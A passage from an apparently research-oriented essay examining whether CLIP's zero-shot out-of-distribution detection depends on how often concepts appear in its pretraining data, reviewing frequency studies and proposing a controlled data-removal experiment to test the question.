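Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made such a count for classification in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, using 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. These include the scene names in SUN397 and the texture names in DTD, the source of the benchmark's Textures set. They searched for each concept in the captions of several public web collections, used an image tagger to find it in the images, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched.

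For CLIP models trained on these collections, zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Going from 100 pretraining examples of a concept to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the pretraining datasets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points.

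Near-copies of the test images in the training data don't fully explain the relationship between frequency and accuracy. Removing the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million lowered accuracy substantially, but the relationship remained.

These results show that CLIP doesn't learn every concept equally well from a large web collection. They make the exposure hypothesis plausible, since a model that classifies a rare concept poorly may also struggle to tell it apart from the listed classes. But they don't show that rare concepts are harder to detect as OOD. MCM can detect a rare object as long as it doesn't match any listed name unusually well, which might be true of an object that CLIP barely recognizes.

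### Accuracy under changed conditions

Much of the evidence that pretraining data explains CLIP's robustness concerns a different task, out-of-distribution generalization, in which a model must correctly label images from the listed classes despite covariate shift. Udandarao and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues, who found that the diversity of the pretraining data was the key to CLIP's performance on this task, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that CLIP does better on test sets that resemble its pretraining data.

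*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) explains that if a model saw images like those in the test set during pretraining, a small drop in accuracy no longer shows that it can handle a real distribution shift. The survey cites a large drop on ObjectNet as a sign that this dataset avoided overlap with the pretraining data.

Exposure to sketches of dogs can help a model label a sketch of a dog, but that doesn't mean the model will reject a sketch of an unlisted animal. The two abilities often change separately. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made CLIP models more accurate but made some of them worse at detection. In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, the self-supervised vision transformers that had higher ID accuracy than the supervised one were much worse at detecting familiar OOD images. Findings about accuracy can therefore suggest what to test in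 a detector, but the detector still needs to be tested directly.

### Images that CLIP is unlikely to have seen

Images of kinds rarely found on the web would test the suspicion most directly. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP is very poor at near-OOD detection when the test images come from an unfamiliar domain, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images significantly outperforms it there. This fits the suspicion, but the ID images in this test are unfamiliar too. CLIP may fail because it can't match them to their class names, as probably happened with the handwritten digits in the tests by Liznerski and colleagues.

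A test of novelty should keep the ID images ordinary and make only the OOD classes new. New photographs of a familiar class, such as ferns, aren't enough, because the class itself may have appeared in pretraining. Suitable classes would be products that went on sale after the training data was collected, or objects that rarely appear online, such as particular laboratory instruments. Medical scans and synthetic images are less suitable because they look so different from ordinary photographs that a detector could reject them for their style alone.

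### An experiment that would decide the question

The clearest test would train the same architecture with and without the OOD concepts. It needs three versions of one training collection:

1. The full collection.
2. The collection without any pair whose caption names, or whose image shows, one of the chosen OOD classes.
3. The collection without an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

One would train a CLIP model on each version, check that the models are equally accurate on the ID classes, and run MCM and NegLabel on the removed classes and on other OOD classes. If exposure matters, the second model should do worse than the third on the removed classes only. If scale matters, the second and third should both do worse than the first. Training a DINO model on the same three image sets would test the effect of language supervision, and repeating the experiment with a convolutional network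 would test the effect of architecture.

I searched briefly and found no published version of this experiment, though someone may still have run it. The closest work I found is by Udandarao and colleagues, who used a pruned collection, but they removed images that resembled classification test sets and measured accuracy and image search, not detection.

Filtering the data would be the hardest part. Captions often fail to mention what an image shows, so the filter would have to check both the image and the caption. In 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of those in another collection, YFCC-15M, the two had no tracked concept in common. The amount removed also matters, because a model that has never seen one species of fern has probably seen many others. The experiment should therefore remove first the species, then all ferns, and then most plants.

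The computation is feasible at a small scale. Liu and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on 10 million images in three days on four graphics cards. But it was much less accurate than OpenAI's (65.8% against 79.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe), so results at this scale might not hold for full-size models.

A test that requires less compute could use existing models. Udandarao and colleagues have counted how often the SUN397 and DTD class names appear in LAION-400M, so one could take a CLIP model trained on that collection, measure MCM's AUROC separately for each scene and texture, and compare it with the class's frequency. Images from the rare classes in Let It Wag! could serve as further OOD data once the ImageNet classes are removed. A positive correlation would support the exposure hypothesis but not prove it, since common and rare classes may also differ in how closely they resemble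 the ID classes.
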